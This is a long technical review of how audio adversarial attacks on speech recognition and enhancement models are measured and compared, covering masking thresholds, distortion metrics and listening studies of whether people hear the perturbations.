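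Distortion figures printed without a minus sign are harder to interpret in *FAAG* (2022), where Miao, Chen and colleagues speed up Carlini and Wagner's attack by altering only the beginning of a recording. In one test they shortened the altered part slightly, and the average distortion rose from 30.87 to 36.28 dB. They read this as more distortion, but if the figures were dB_x without the minus sign, like the labels on the clips, it would mean less. Their printed formula doesn't show which reading is right, because it compares the altered recording with the original and would give about 0 dB for any small perturbation. The figures make most sense as the perturbation's own level relative to one unit, which gives peaks of about 35 and 65 units. For a recording that peaks at 10,000 units, those would be −49 and −44 dB relative to the recording.

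Carlini and Wagner's three sets of clips attack Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and the targets are other sentences from Common Voice. The page lists seven sentences and doesn't mark which, if any, belong to unaltered recordings. They range in length from "everyone seemed very excited", in the −50 dB set, to an 81-character sentence about a signal light, in the −20 dB set. If both are targets, the difference in length alone would account for about 5 dB, at Carlini and Wagner's rate of 0.1 dB per character.

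No sentence appears in more than one set, so visitors to the page can't hear the same recording and target at all three levels. If they hear less noise in the −50 dB set, they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the level and how much from the recording.

The −50 dB clips are also unusual, since 95% of the distortions in Carlini and Wagner's main experiment were between −15 and −45 dB. They may come from exceptionally easy pairs of recording and target, or from the improved loss, which gave a mean distortion of −38 dB. The −20 dB clips could be hard cases or the results of searches that stopped early. The sets illustrate how different levels sound, but they don't show how often an attack succeeds at each level.

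Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, defined the masking loss in a 2019 paper and compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's, but they gave no masking loss for these clips or any others in the main text or appendix. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* also describes a masking penalty without giving its values. The closest published figures are the average excesses over the threshold from the attack on Kaldi, but they can't replace values from the three sets because they involve different recordings, a different recogniser and a different version of the threshold.

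### Turning one perturbation down

For a single perturbation, the effect of a lower level is easy to calculate. The masking threshold depends only on the original recording, so turning the perturbation down by g decibels reduces its excess in every frequency bin by g. If e_k is the original excess in bin k, the masking loss becomes:

$$\ell_\theta(g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max\{e_k - g,\; 0\}$$

The table applies this to a frame of four bins, starting from a perturbation at −20 dB.

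| dB_x | Excess in each bin | Masking loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 22, 10, 4 and −5 dB | 9 dB |
| −35 dB | 7, −5, −11 and −20 dB | 1.75 dB |
| −50 dB | −8, −20, −26 and −35 dB | 0 dB |

The first 15 dB of reduction lowers the masking loss by 7.25 dB, and the next 15 dB lowers it by only 1.75 dB. The loss falls more slowly as bins drop below the threshold, because those bins no longer contribute. At the start, three of the four bins are above the threshold, so each decibel of reduction lowers the loss by 0.75 dB. After 10 dB, only one bin remains above it, and each further decibel lowers the loss by 0.25 dB. The loss reaches zero at −42 dB and stays there at quieter levels.

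Qin and colleagues measure the loss in units of power during optimisation. If the threshold is the same in all four bins, the step from −20 to −35 dB removes 98% of the loss in power, compared with 81% of the loss in decibels.

An attacker can't usually get a −35 dB example by turning down a −20 dB one, because the quieter copy may no longer produce the target text. The attacker has to search again under the tighter limit, and the new perturbation may have a different shape. Suppose a perturbation at −20 dB switches between 1,000 and −1,000 units during one loud tenth of a clip and is zero elsewhere. A replacement at −35 dB might switch between 178 and −178 units throughout. Its peak is 15 dB lower, but its total energy is only 5 dB lower, and most of that energy is outside the loud part. If the loud part completely masked the first perturbation, the −35 dB one has the higher masking loss.

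Separately optimised clips therefore needn't follow the pattern in the table, although a very low level makes a low masking loss more likely. Vadillo and Santana's stricter measure compares a perturbation with the quiet background around a spoken word. On their clip page, a perturbation with a dB_x of −50 dB measures −32 dB this way, and another at −57 dB measures −40 dB. But two clips that both have a dB_x of −48 dB measure −25 and −30 dB, so they differ by 5 dB where a perturbation is easiest to hear. Masking loss could vary more because, unlike their measure, it separates frequencies.

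### When the louder perturbation has the lower masking loss

When attacks shape their perturbations differently, ranking them by level can give the opposite order from ranking them by masking loss. In the four bins below, one perturbation has the same level in every bin, while the other stays 5 dB below the masking threshold.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Combined level | Masking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
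| Threshold | 65 dB | 60 dB | 30 dB | 5 dB | | |
| Even perturbation | 35 dB | 35 dB | 35 dB | 35 dB | 41 dB | 8.75 dB |
| Shaped perturbation | 60 dB | 55 dB | 25 dB | 0 dB | 61 dB | 0 dB |

The shaped perturbation has a masking loss of zero even though it has about 100 times the energy of the even one. Likewise, a −20 dB set from a masking-based attack could have a lower masking loss than a −35 dB set from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

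Szurley and Kolter come close to demonstrating this with real speech, since their masking penalty gave the perturbation more energy but improved the PESQ score, a computed estimate of speech quality. (Their results table gives α as 0 for the attack without the penalty, but their text and formula make it 1.)

In Szurley and Kolter's spectrograms, which plot energy by time and frequency, the perturbation made without the penalty spread almost evenly over all frequencies. With α at 0.5, most of it moved to higher frequencies, especially where the original contained no speech. The recording offers little masking in those stretches, and they attribute the shift to the threshold in quiet.

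Their limit on total energy also lets a perturbation concentrate in a few places and reach a higher peak there than a cap on each sample would allow. The attack would score worse on dB_x because of those peaks, even if the recording masks them.

*An Integrated Algorithm* reports a larger contrast. Listeners preferred the clips from its masking-based attack, even though their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was almost 16 dB lower than that of clips from the attack that penalises energy. Both experiments show that the perturbation with more energy can score better on quality, but neither includes masking losses, so they don't show how much those losses differ.

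### Why published masking losses are hard to compare

The same audio file can have different masking losses in two papers because they calculate the loss differently, for example with different analysis frame lengths. With the power formula that Qin and colleagues use, doubling the frame length leaves the level of a steady tone unchanged but lowers a steady hiss by 3 dB in each bin, because the hiss is divided among twice as many bins. Qin and colleagues use frames of 128 milliseconds, whereas Szurley and Kolter give 10 to 20 milliseconds as typical for speech. Going from 20 to 128 milliseconds would lower the hiss by about 8 dB in each bin. If the loudest sounds in the recording are steady tones, this change alone could reduce the excess of a hiss-like perturbation over the masking threshold by the same amount.

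The assumed playback level matters most in pauses. Two copies of an adversarial example, one at a tenth of the other's amplitude, have the same dB_x. They also have the same masking loss under Qin and colleagues' method if it scales each recording's highest level to 96 dB. A method with a fixed reference would place the quieter copy 20 dB lower but leave the threshold in quiet unchanged, so the perturbation's excess over that threshold in a silent pause could fall by as much as 20 dB.

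The choice of masking rule can shift the threshold by several more decibels. Qin and colleagues' tonal rule puts the threshold around noisy sounds 4 to 6 dB lower than the rule for noise maskers does. If a perturbation sits 4 dB above the tonal threshold throughout an "s", its masking loss there is 4 dB under the tonal rule and about zero under the noise rule.

Whether an attack appears to have improved can depend on which bins are averaged. Suppose the perturbation's excesses over the masking threshold in four bins are 22, 10, 4 and −5 dB. Qin and colleagues average over all the bins, counting any below the threshold as zero, which gives 9 dB. Averaging over only the bins above the threshold gives 12 dB. If the attacker turns the perturbation down by 4 dB, the excesses become 18, 6, 0 and −9 dB. The average over all the bins falls to 6 dB, but the average over the bins still above the threshold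 stays at 12 dB.

Averaging over time causes the same problem. Miao and colleagues needed to alter as little as 14.79% of a recording. If the average excess in that part were 6 dB, the average over the whole clip would be only 0.9 dB. Adding untouched speech to the end would lower that average further without making the altered part any harder to hear. Using the worst frame instead of the average would avoid this dilution, but a single click could determine the result.

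*An Integrated Algorithm* also multiplies its penalty by the square root of a reference length divided by the clip's length. This halves the penalty for a clip four times as long as the reference, so a published value that included this factor would not be the average excess.

A higher sampling rate can lower the loss in a similar way. A 16 kHz recording holds frequencies up to 8 kHz, and one at 48 kHz holds up to 24 kHz. Converting an adversarial example from 16 to 48 kHz with the same frame length in milliseconds triples the number of bins, but the new bins contain almost none of the perturbation. A masking loss of 9 dB becomes 3 dB, although the file sounds the same.

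Because of these differences, a masking loss is useful mainly for ranking perturbations that one person has measured with one program. Readers could compare a published value with one from elsewhere only if it came with the details of the calculation.

### What a fair comparison would require

The evaluator would measure the finished audio files from every attack with the same implementation of the masking threshold. The attacks' own penalty values couldn't replace this measurement, even if they used the same units. An attack will also tend to do best on the threshold it used during optimisation. Adding a second threshold that none of the attacks had used would show whether that advantage persists under a different masking model.

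A comparison would also need to use the same recordings and target texts for every attack, because these can matter as much as the method. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, the energy-based attack on 50 recordings with the target "Please open the door" produced SNRs spread fairly evenly from about 17 to 33 dB. With that spread, the average of two randomly chosen recordings would typically differ from the true average by about 3 dB, while the average of all 50 would differ by less than 1 dB. The two-sentence sets on Carlini and Wagner's page are therefore much too small for comparing methods. Changing the target phrase had less effect, with average SNRs between 21.00 and 24.38 dB for the four phrases.

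Average distortion is also comparable only between attacks with equal success rates. *An Integrated Algorithm* includes an attack that penalises energy and must survive simulated room echoes. With the target phrase "Please open the door", it succeeded on 98% of recordings, with an average SNR of 14.76 dB. With a longer phrase, it succeeded on only 54%, but the average SNR was better, at 17.52 dB. The longer phrase was probably no easier to hide, so if the average excludes failures, it may have improved because the hardest recordings dropped out. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing attacks only on the recording-target pairs where all of them succeeded, and reporting failures separately.

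A fair comparison also requires the same definition of success. Carlini and Wagner require an exact match, while Miao and colleagues report the percentage of correct characters, which averaged 90.37% in one setting. *An Integrated Algorithm* counts an attack as successful if the right text appears at any point during optimisation. The decoding method, which turns the recogniser's scores into text, matters as well. Szurley and Kolter use greedy decoding, which is the easier target for Carlini and Wagner's improved attack, so Szurley and Kolter's results may not carry over to a recogniser that uses beam search.

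Results should include the distribution as well as the mean. Carlini and Wagner's 95% interval is informative because an attack with a mean of −31 dB and a few examples near −15 dB will sometimes produce obvious noise. For masking, it would also help to report the share of bins above the threshold, which shows how fast the loss would fall if the attacker made the perturbation quieter. Separate figures for speech and pauses would show whether an attack with a low average still adds noise during the pauses.

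Qin and colleagues' listening study met several of these conditions. They made two adversarial versions of each of 100 recordings, one with their own attack and one with Carlini and Wagner's, using the same target text for both. Both attacks always succeeded. If they had measured all 200 files against one threshold, they could have compared the attacks' masking losses directly, although their own attack was built to satisfy that threshold.

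### Smallest distortion and fixed distortion

Carlini and Wagner report, for each pair of recording and target, the smallest distortion at which they could find a working example. The alternative is to fix the distortion in advance and report how often the attack succeeds. This success rate can be calculated from the first measure, since the rate at a fixed level d is the share of pairs whose smallest working distortion is at most d.

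The estimates below are rough conversions of Carlini and Wagner's published figures. They assume that the distortions follow a bell curve and that the improved attack has the same spread as the basic one.

| Fixed dB_x | Basic attack (mean −31 dB) | Improved attack (mean −38 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | about 92% | about 99% |
| −35 dB | about 30% | about 65% |
| −50 dB | under 1% | about 6% |

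By smallest distortion, the improved attack is 7 dB better. By success rate, it leads by 7 percentage points at −20 dB, where nearly all attempts succeed, by 35 points at −35 dB, and by about 5 points at −50 dB, where nearly all fail. A benchmark that tests only one level could make the improvement look large or negligible. These estimates also reflect the improved attack's easier task, greedy decoding, and they may be low because an attack designed for one fixed level could find examples that a gradually tightening search misses.

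The smallest distortion an attack finds depends on how hard the attacker searched. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps, which took about an hour per example on a single graphics processor. Miao and colleagues use 1,000 steps by default and tighten their distortion limit at most once every 100 steps, so at most ten times. *WaveGuard* tests its defences with attacks that start with a distortion cap of 500 units and lower it by 20% after each success. Each reduction is 1.9 dB, so this kind of search can stop almost 2 dB above a level that would also have worked.

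Failed attacks are another problem for this approach, because an attack that never succeeds has no smallest distortion. A success rate at a fixed distortion level includes failures, which makes it better for testing defences. A defence that blocks half the attacks and leaves the rest unchanged would halve the success rate, but it might not change the average distortion of the attacks that still succeed.

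*WaveGuard* gives 400 units as the maximum distortion for Qin and colleagues, but their masking-based attack removes the cap in its second stage. The figure may come from their attack for simulated rooms, which first finds the smallest cap that works in one simulated room, then adds a fixed 300 or 400 units so that the example will work in others. The attack succeeded 62.96% of the time with the smaller addition and 64.64% with the larger one. Because the starting cap differs between recordings, neither rate was measured at one fixed distortion.

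### Fixed limits in benchmarks and recent papers

Benchmarks usually fix the SNR. Armory, an open-source testbed for attacks and defences, uses SNRs of 20, 30 and 40 dB, so the perturbation's average amplitude is 10%, 3.2% or 1% of the recording's. An SNR of 20 dB isn't equivalent to the −20 dB set on Carlini and Wagner's page. For a steady hiss added to speech, that SNR could correspond to a dB_x near −35 dB.

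*An Integrated Algorithm* says that results are hard to compare because researchers rarely use the same model or set-up. It builds on robust_speech, a framework by Olivier and Raj that provides many targeted and untargeted attacks, along with tools for training and evaluating recognisers. Shared code lets researchers test every attack with the same recogniser, recordings and limit, although perturbations at the same SNR can still differ in how audible they are.

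*TransferBreaker* (2026) evaluates roughly four hours of Polish speech from Common Voice, altered at a strict SNR of 27 dB, which leaves the perturbation with about 1/500 of the speech's energy. The perturbation is a steady hiss whose energy varies by only about 5% from frame to frame, so it is as strong in the pauses as under the words. In a pause 40 dB quieter than the recording's average, the hiss would be 13 dB stronger than the background.

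The paper reports a score of 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a computed measure of how intelligible speech remains, and 3.0 on PESQ, which estimates speech quality. It attributes the loss of quality mainly to noise between words and acknowledges that people may faintly hear it there. The high STOI score supports the claim that people can still understand the speech, but it is weak evidence of whether they notice the hiss. Szurley and Kolter's masking-based examples scored a full point higher on PESQ, at 4.0, even though their SNR of 24.1 dB means they had about twice as much noise energy relative to the speech. The recordings and attacks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of masking, but it does show that SNR and estimated quality are only loosely related.

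Other recent papers use a masking threshold to set their limits. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* tests tolerances of 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB above the threshold, with a separate limit on the perturbation's energy. The experiments use the same 100 randomly chosen pairs of a noisy recording and a target sentence at every setting, with 150 optimisation steps per pair, so results within the paper are fairly easy to compare. Comparisons with attacks on clean speech are harder because the threshold is calculated from the noisy recording. Background noise masks sounds that would be audible in a clean recording, so the same tolerance can permit a stronger perturbation.

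*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) treats the masking threshold as an upper bound on the perturbation's power in each frame and frequency bin. A perturbation that meets the bound has a masking loss of zero, and the paper describes it as imperceptible "in principle". The bound fixes the amount of masking as an SNR limit fixes the amount of energy, so researchers can compare attacks by how much damage they do within it. But the paper modifies the usual threshold calculation, partly to give the attack more power, so another team would need the same modified threshold to set the same limit.

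## Do listeners notice perturbations that the masking model calls inaudible?

Listeners often notice these perturbations, particularly when they can compare the altered clip with the original. Attacks that use a masking threshold are harder to hear than attacks that ignore masking, but in two studies people still picked out the original more often than chance. The masking model may be wrong, or listeners may be hearing only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold, which most of these attacks allow. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the masking loss of every clip they play to listeners.

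### What each test asks of a listener

Researchers have used six main kinds of listening test on adversarial audio. The table lists them roughly in order of how hard they are for an attack to pass.

| Listener's task | Clips played | Result if nobody hears the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the words | One | As many errors as for originals |
| Say whether there is noise | One | "Yes" as often as for originals |
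| Rate the quality | Several versions, including the original | The same ratings as the original |
| Say whether two clips are the same | Two | "Yes" as often as for two copies of one file |
| Pick the original | Two | 50% correct |
| Match X to A or B (ABX) | Three | 50% correct |

People differ in how readily they report a faint noise, so a yes-or-no question has no fixed chance level. Researchers therefore mix in unaltered clips and compare the answers for altered and unaltered clips.

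The last two tests force a choice between two answers. They can reveal fainter differences than a yes-or-no question because a listener with only a slight suspicion still has to act on it. Picking the original requires some idea of what unaltered speech sounds like, whereas an ABX test only requires matching two sounds. Someone asked to pick the original may hear the difference clearly but choose the wrong clip because they mistake the hiss for room noise in the original recording.

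A simple model converts these scores into an estimate of how often people heard something. If listeners hear the difference in a share h of trials and guess in the rest, the proportion of correct answers is:

$$c = h + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1+h}{2}$$

A score of 66%, for example, suggests that people heard a difference in about 32% of trials.

Some researchers ask people to rank several altered versions of a recording without including the original. This ranking can't show whether listeners notice a perturbation, because one version has to come first even if all of them are obviously noisy.

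### What a small test can miss

If a listening test has few trials, a score close to 50% is weak evidence that people hear nothing. Suppose listeners hear a perturbation in 20% of trials and guess in the rest, so they answer correctly 60% of the time. In a test with 20 trials, they would need at least 15 correct answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, and they would get that many only about 13% of the time. With 200 trials, the test would detect the difference about 86% of the time.

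Adding trials doesn't make up for having few listeners, because hearing and attention vary from person to person. If one person in ten always hears the perturbation and the rest always guess, the average score is only 55%. A study with five listeners would have a 59% chance of including nobody who hears it.

In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked speech models that developers train on unlabelled recordings and then adapt to tasks such as recognising words or identifying speakers. Their attack limits how much any sample can change but doesn't use a masking threshold. Five listeners heard 36 pairs of original and altered clips, each with a reference copy of one of the two, and chose the clip that sounded more like the reference. They were right 58.89% of the time.

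If every listener judged every pair, the 58.89% that Wu and colleagues report is 106 correct answers out of 180. People who were only guessing would land at least that far from 50% about 2% of the time, so the result is evidence that the listeners sometimes heard a difference, perhaps in 18% of trials. This calculation treats all the answers as independent, although one attentive listener could have supplied many of the correct ones. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the altered clips are hard to distinguish from the originals, and they write in their abstract that the test "verifies the imperceptibility" of the attacks.

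### Transcribing the words

Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could understand the original speech in their adversarial examples and whether they could make out the hidden text. In a soundproofed chamber, 22 people transcribed 21 clips over headphones, replaying each clip as often as they liked. Nine clips were originals, nine were adversarial examples and three contained only the perturbation. The listeners made many mistakes even with the originals, because none of them was a native English speaker and the newspaper sentences were difficult.

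Listeners' word error rate was 12.59% when transcribing the originals and 12.61% when transcribing the adversarial examples. Measured against the hidden text, the transcripts had an error rate far above 100%, and the few words that matched were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that the original sentence also contained. Nobody recognised any speech when the perturbation played alone.

This is good evidence that people couldn't understand the hidden text, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't hear the perturbation, because people can transcribe speech accurately through plainly audible noise. The 25 listeners in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* did so. Three of them heard extra words in the background, but only one identified part of the target phrase, the word "please", in a clip made without masking.

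### Single clips and direct comparisons

Two studies asked people about original recordings, clips with masked perturbations, and clips from an attack that ignores masking. Qin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same recordings as the unmasked comparison. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person did 20 tasks of the same kind and could replay the clips. The researchers discarded the answers of three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

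The participants in *An Integrated Algorithm* were the researchers' colleagues and friends, mostly in their twenties. They answered in a web browser wherever they chose, 64% with headphones and the rest with loudspeakers, and 88% described their surroundings as mostly or completely silent. For each question in the table below, they judged two clips or pairs of each kind, so each percentage is based on about 50 answers. The comparison attack was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalises the perturbation's energy.

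| Answer | Study | Original | Attack without masking | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in a single clip | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| Single clip is clean | *An Integrated Algorithm* | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Identical to the original | *An Integrated Algorithm* | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Picked the original correctly | Qin and colleagues | – | 82% | 66% |
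| Picked the original correctly | *An Integrated Algorithm* | – | 80% | 80% |

Masking made a large difference to single clips in the crowd study, but the true gap between masked clips and originals could be larger than the four percentage points in the table. If the 77 people were split evenly among the three questions, and their answers evenly among the three kinds of clip, each single-clip percentage is based on about 170 answers, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 13 points. Across the whole study, people became about 3% better at telling altered clips from clean ones in the second half of their session.

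The masked clips in *An Integrated Algorithm* did much worse, possibly for several reasons. Its threshold allows larger perturbations in noisy sounds. The question mentioned artifacts and manipulations as well as noise, which may have made people listen more critically. The audio player also displayed a small waveform of each clip. The masked perturbations had nearly half the average amplitude of the recordings, so some participants may have seen the difference as well as heard it.

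The crowd study's two comparison tests give different estimates of how often listeners heard the masked perturbation. Corrected for guessing, their 66% score on the forced-choice test implies that they heard it in about 32% of trials. In the other test, they called masked pairs identical only slightly less often than truly identical pairs. If listeners answered as they did for identical pairs whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in only about 11% of trials.

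The instructions probably explain much of this gap. People asked to pick the original knew that one clip had been modified, so they had reason to search for a difference and use even a faint impression. They could dismiss the same impression as imagination when asked whether two clips were identical. The higher estimate is therefore the better measure of whether the perturbation was audible at all.

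Listeners' other answers in *An Integrated Algorithm* indicate that masking had an effect, even though they scored 80% on both attacks. Nobody called a clip from the energy-based attack identical to the original, so listeners evidently heard a difference every time. Some apparently still chose the wrong clip, since they should have picked the original almost every time if they had also known which version was natural. For the masked attack, a score of 80% is about what one would expect if people heard the difference in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest.

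The 44% figure is the share of answers that called the masked clip and the original "identical". The paper describes it as the share of participants who couldn't tell them apart, but each person judged two pairs, and someone who answers "identical" may still be able to hear a difference. When they had to choose, the same people picked the original 80% of the time.

### Louder perturbations that sound better

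Participants in the same study also ranked four altered versions of a recording by quality and clarity, with 1 as the best rank. The masked version averaged 1.18 and the energy-based attack's version averaged 2.58, although the masked perturbation had about 37 times as much energy relative to the recording. The rankings support the abstract's claim that masking improved how the clips sounded, but the abstract's claim of a better SNR is wrong.

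Schönherr and colleagues measured quality with a MUSHRA test, a standard method in which people compare several versions of a sound with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and an "anchor", which the researchers expect to sound worst. Here the anchor was an adversarial example made without masking thresholds. The other three versions used thresholds with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB.

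Thirty people wearing headphones in a soundproofed chamber rated three recordings of speech, three of music and three of birdsong. The researchers excluded three people who too often rated the hidden original below 90 or the anchor, the worst version, above 90. Excluding them makes the test stricter because the remaining listeners could hear the difference between the two.

The remaining 27 listeners gave the original 100 points in almost every case. They rated the masked versions significantly higher than the anchor but usually lower than the original. The masked versions came closest to the original for one birdsong recording, where many of their ratings were above 80 and similar to the original's.

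The tolerance had surprisingly little effect on ratings. They were slightly higher at 0 dB than at the other settings, but only the difference between 0 and 40 dB was significant. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the small effect to the extra steps that stricter settings need.

In a separate comparison of successful examples, the average SNR was 15.88 dB without thresholds and between 17.93 and 21.76 dB with them. The masked versions in the listening test may therefore have sounded better partly because their perturbations had less energy. That explanation doesn't apply to *An Integrated Algorithm*, where the masked perturbations had far more energy and still sounded better.

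Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Beyond L_p clipping*. Their attack adjusts the perturbation at each step to fit the masking threshold, but many steps can add up to more than the threshold allows. They recruited 100 native English speakers with headsets through Mechanical Turk and played them six pairs of clips. Each pair contained one clip from their attack and one from Carlini and Wagner's, with the same transcription. They also played four pairs of identical clips to check that people were paying attention.

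Depending on the pair of clips, 83% to 97% of participants found Carlini and Wagner's clip noisier. Of those, 67% to 98% found the noise at least slightly annoying. The crowd study by Qin and colleagues had a similar result, with people preferring the masked clip to Carlini and Wagner's 83% of the time.

According to the abstract, 80 of the 100 participants found all the masked clips less noisy than Carlini and Wagner's. The results table can't confirm this, because it gives only a percentage for each pair, and those percentages would fit any number from 30 to 83. More importantly, nobody compared a masked clip with an original. The study is strong evidence that the masked attack sounds better than Carlini and Wagner's, but it doesn't show that the perturbation is inaudible or even quiet.

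### Perturbations that must survive a room

Masking is much less effective when a perturbation also has to work despite echoes. Qin and colleagues repeated their three experiments with examples built to work in simulated rooms, some made with the masking penalty and some without it.

| Answer | Room-robust | Room-robust and masked |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a single clip (6% for originals) | 100% | 83% |
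| Picked the original correctly | 97% | 89% |
| Different from the original | 95% | 71% |

When people compared the two altered versions directly, they judged the masked one to have less distortion 91% of the time. Listeners could still easily tell it from the original, scoring 89% on a forced-choice test. Corrected for guessing, that score means they heard the difference in about 78% of trials. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, listeners called only 6% of the masked, room-robust clips clean and never judged one identical to the original.

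Listeners reported noise in 6% of the original clips here, compared with 19% in the earlier experiment. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the obviously noisy clips in the new test, which made the clean ones easier to recognise. How often people report noise in a clip therefore depends partly on which other clips they hear. The 23% who heard noise in the earlier masked clips might also have been different if that test had left out Carlini and Wagner's noisier examples.

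### A lower threshold and expert listeners

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* uses a stricter limit than the usual masking model in response to the earlier listening results. It lowers the whole threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. It also accounts for masking before and after a loud sound, two additions that can raise the threshold in places. After each step, the attack reduces any frequency component that exceeds the resulting threshold.

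Specialists in audio and multimedia then took an ABX test. The paper reports that the perturbation was "generally imperceptible, with some variance between participants and samples". This is the best evidence among these studies that a masking limit can hide a perturbation from attentive listeners, because the attack enforces the limit and experts are more likely than crowd workers to hear a perturbation. But the study was small, and the variation suggests that some experts heard something in some clips. It also doesn't show that the usual threshold is low enough, since most of the perturbation had to stay well below it.

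The attack could work under a stricter limit because making noise-removal software turn speech into gibberish is easier than producing a chosen sentence. The experts also transcribed the software's output to check that the attack had worked, but their errors don't show whether the perturbation was audible in the input.

In addition to using experts, the researchers applied five computed measures to both the altered recordings and the software's output. STOI measures intelligibility, and ViSQOL estimates quality by comparing a clip with a clean reference. DNSMOS and NISQA are neural networks that estimate quality from a single clip. The fifth is the share of words that Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes correctly. These computed measures made it practical to test 20 utterances for each model and setting.

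Computed measures can differ from what people hear. Some attempts to make the software produce a chosen sentence scored as successes on the measures, but listeners didn't hear that sentence in the output. When the researchers tried using the neural measures as the attack's objective, the attack produced outputs that fooled the measures themselves. An attacker who optimised a perturbation against a computed measure of audibility could likewise end up with a good score and a noise that people can hear.

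### Can anyone verify that a perturbation is imperceptible?

Travers and colleagues argue that imperceptibility is impossible to verify. They define a perturbation as imperceptible if people can't distinguish the altered recording from the original across a variety of listening conditions. Whether someone hears a difference depends on training, equipment, volume, hearing and background noise, and no experiment can cover every combination. When they listened to attacks themselves, changes in volume or concentration affected what they heard, even with the same equipment.

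The listening studies support the premise because people improved during a session, changed their judgments of clean clips when the other clips changed, and differed from one another even when all were experts. The conclusion also holds for the broadest claim, that no person could hear the perturbation under any conditions, because no finite test can establish that claim.

A researcher could test a narrower claim, that people score no more than 55% in an ABX test with specified clips, headphones, playback level and type of listener. That score corresponds to hearing the difference in at most 10% of trials. If listeners can't hear any difference, a test with about 600 trials would have roughly an 80% chance of establishing this limit with 95% confidence. Thirty people could complete that many by doing 20 trials each. Reporting each person's score would help reveal a keen listener whose result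 the average might hide.

Travers and colleagues seem to accept that claims of imperceptibility are testable, since they recommend soundproofed rooms and controlled headphones for such studies. These claims are much easier to refute than to support. The precautions matter most when listeners hear no difference, because poor equipment or a noisy room could be the reason. But if crowd workers with ordinary headphones can pick out the original, people in a quiet laboratory probably can too.

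Travers and colleagues propose plausibility as an alternative standard. An altered recording is plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs believe it could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. The researchers tested this on attacks against systems that identify speakers. None of the attacks used a masking threshold. Crowd workers first heard six clips with the expected ratings, then rated 30 more as normal, abnormal or unsure. The researchers kept 119 of 150 submissions after checking for people who couldn't hear the clips or answered at random.

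The listeners rated 93.7% of songs with hidden commands as abnormal, presumably because a song is out of place in a voice-identification system. They also rated 46.2% of noisy but genuine recordings as abnormal. When the attacks could change each sample only slightly (by about 33 units in a 16-bit file, if full scale is 1), two of them were rated "normal" almost as often as clean recordings. With a limit 100 times larger, one of those two was still rated "normal" slightly more often than the noisy genuine recordings. An attacker who only needs a recording to seem plausible can therefore use a perturbation that people clearly hear.

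Crowd workers' uncontrolled equipment can affect whether they find a recording plausible, although Travers and colleagues consider it irrelevant. Listeners in their study were more likely to call genuine recordings abnormal when those recordings were noisy, and whether people notice noise depends on their headphones and volume. These conditions affect plausibility less than imperceptibility, because listeners can hear some noise and still accept the recording. But both kinds of test support claims only about particular listeners, clips and conditions.

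## What does the masking constraint cost an attacker, and can a defender exploit it?

An attacker who keeps a perturbation below the masking threshold has to leave some frequencies and moments almost untouched, even if changes there would affect the recogniser most. As a result, attacks fail more often, and the perturbation has less energy to survive playback in a room. A defender can also calculate the threshold and remove or drown out whatever lies below it.

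### Relaxing the threshold

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* shows what attackers gain as they relax the masking threshold by a tolerance λ. It tests three kinds of enhancement model. The direct model outputs the cleaned speech. The filtering model predicts a multiplier for each frequency component of the noisy recording. The diffusion model adds random noise to the recording and removes noise in 25 steps, with fresh randomness at each step.

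Five versions of OpenAI's Whisper transcribe the cleaned speech, and the paper averages their WER against the attacker's sentence (lower is better for the attacker). POLQA, a program similar to PESQ, compares the altered input with the original, and a higher score means a less noticeable change. All results below use the same energy budget (ε = 10).

| Model | Tolerance λ | WER against the target | SNR | POLQA |
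|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No masking | 15% | 8.2 dB | 2.72 |
| Direct | 40 dB | 20% | 10.0 dB | 2.98 |
| Direct | 20 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| Direct | 10 dB | 49% | 12.1 dB | 3.05 |
| Direct | 0 dB | 137% | 7.9 dB | 2.55 |
| Filtering | 40 dB | 23% | 10.4 dB | 2.96 |
| Filtering | 20 dB | 23% | 12.9 dB | 3.14 |
| Filtering | 0 dB | 134% | 8.5 dB | 2.58 |
| Diffusion | 40 dB | 71% | 6.6 dB | 2.72 |
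| Diffusion | 20 dB | 80% | 7.9 dB | 2.80 |
| Diffusion | 10 dB | 115% | 10.3 dB | 3.17 |

For the direct and filtering models, tightening λ from 40 to 20 dB made the perturbation quieter without raising the WER. Tightening it to 0 dB ruined the attack and didn't hide the perturbation any better. The SNR fell, and so did the POLQA score, which takes hearing into account. This suggests that the attack hadn't just moved energy under loud sounds. It may have kept adding noise as it failed, until it reached the energy budget.

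The clear trade-off that the paper describes between success and audibility holds mainly for the energy budget. With λ at 20 dB, cutting the budget from 10 to 6 raised the direct model's WER from 20% to 45% and its POLQA score from 3.19 to 4.03. Cutting λ from 20 to 10 dB weakened the attack by a similar amount, to a WER of 49%, but POLQA fell slightly. Nobody listened to these clips, so the comparison depends on how well POLQA predicts what people hear.

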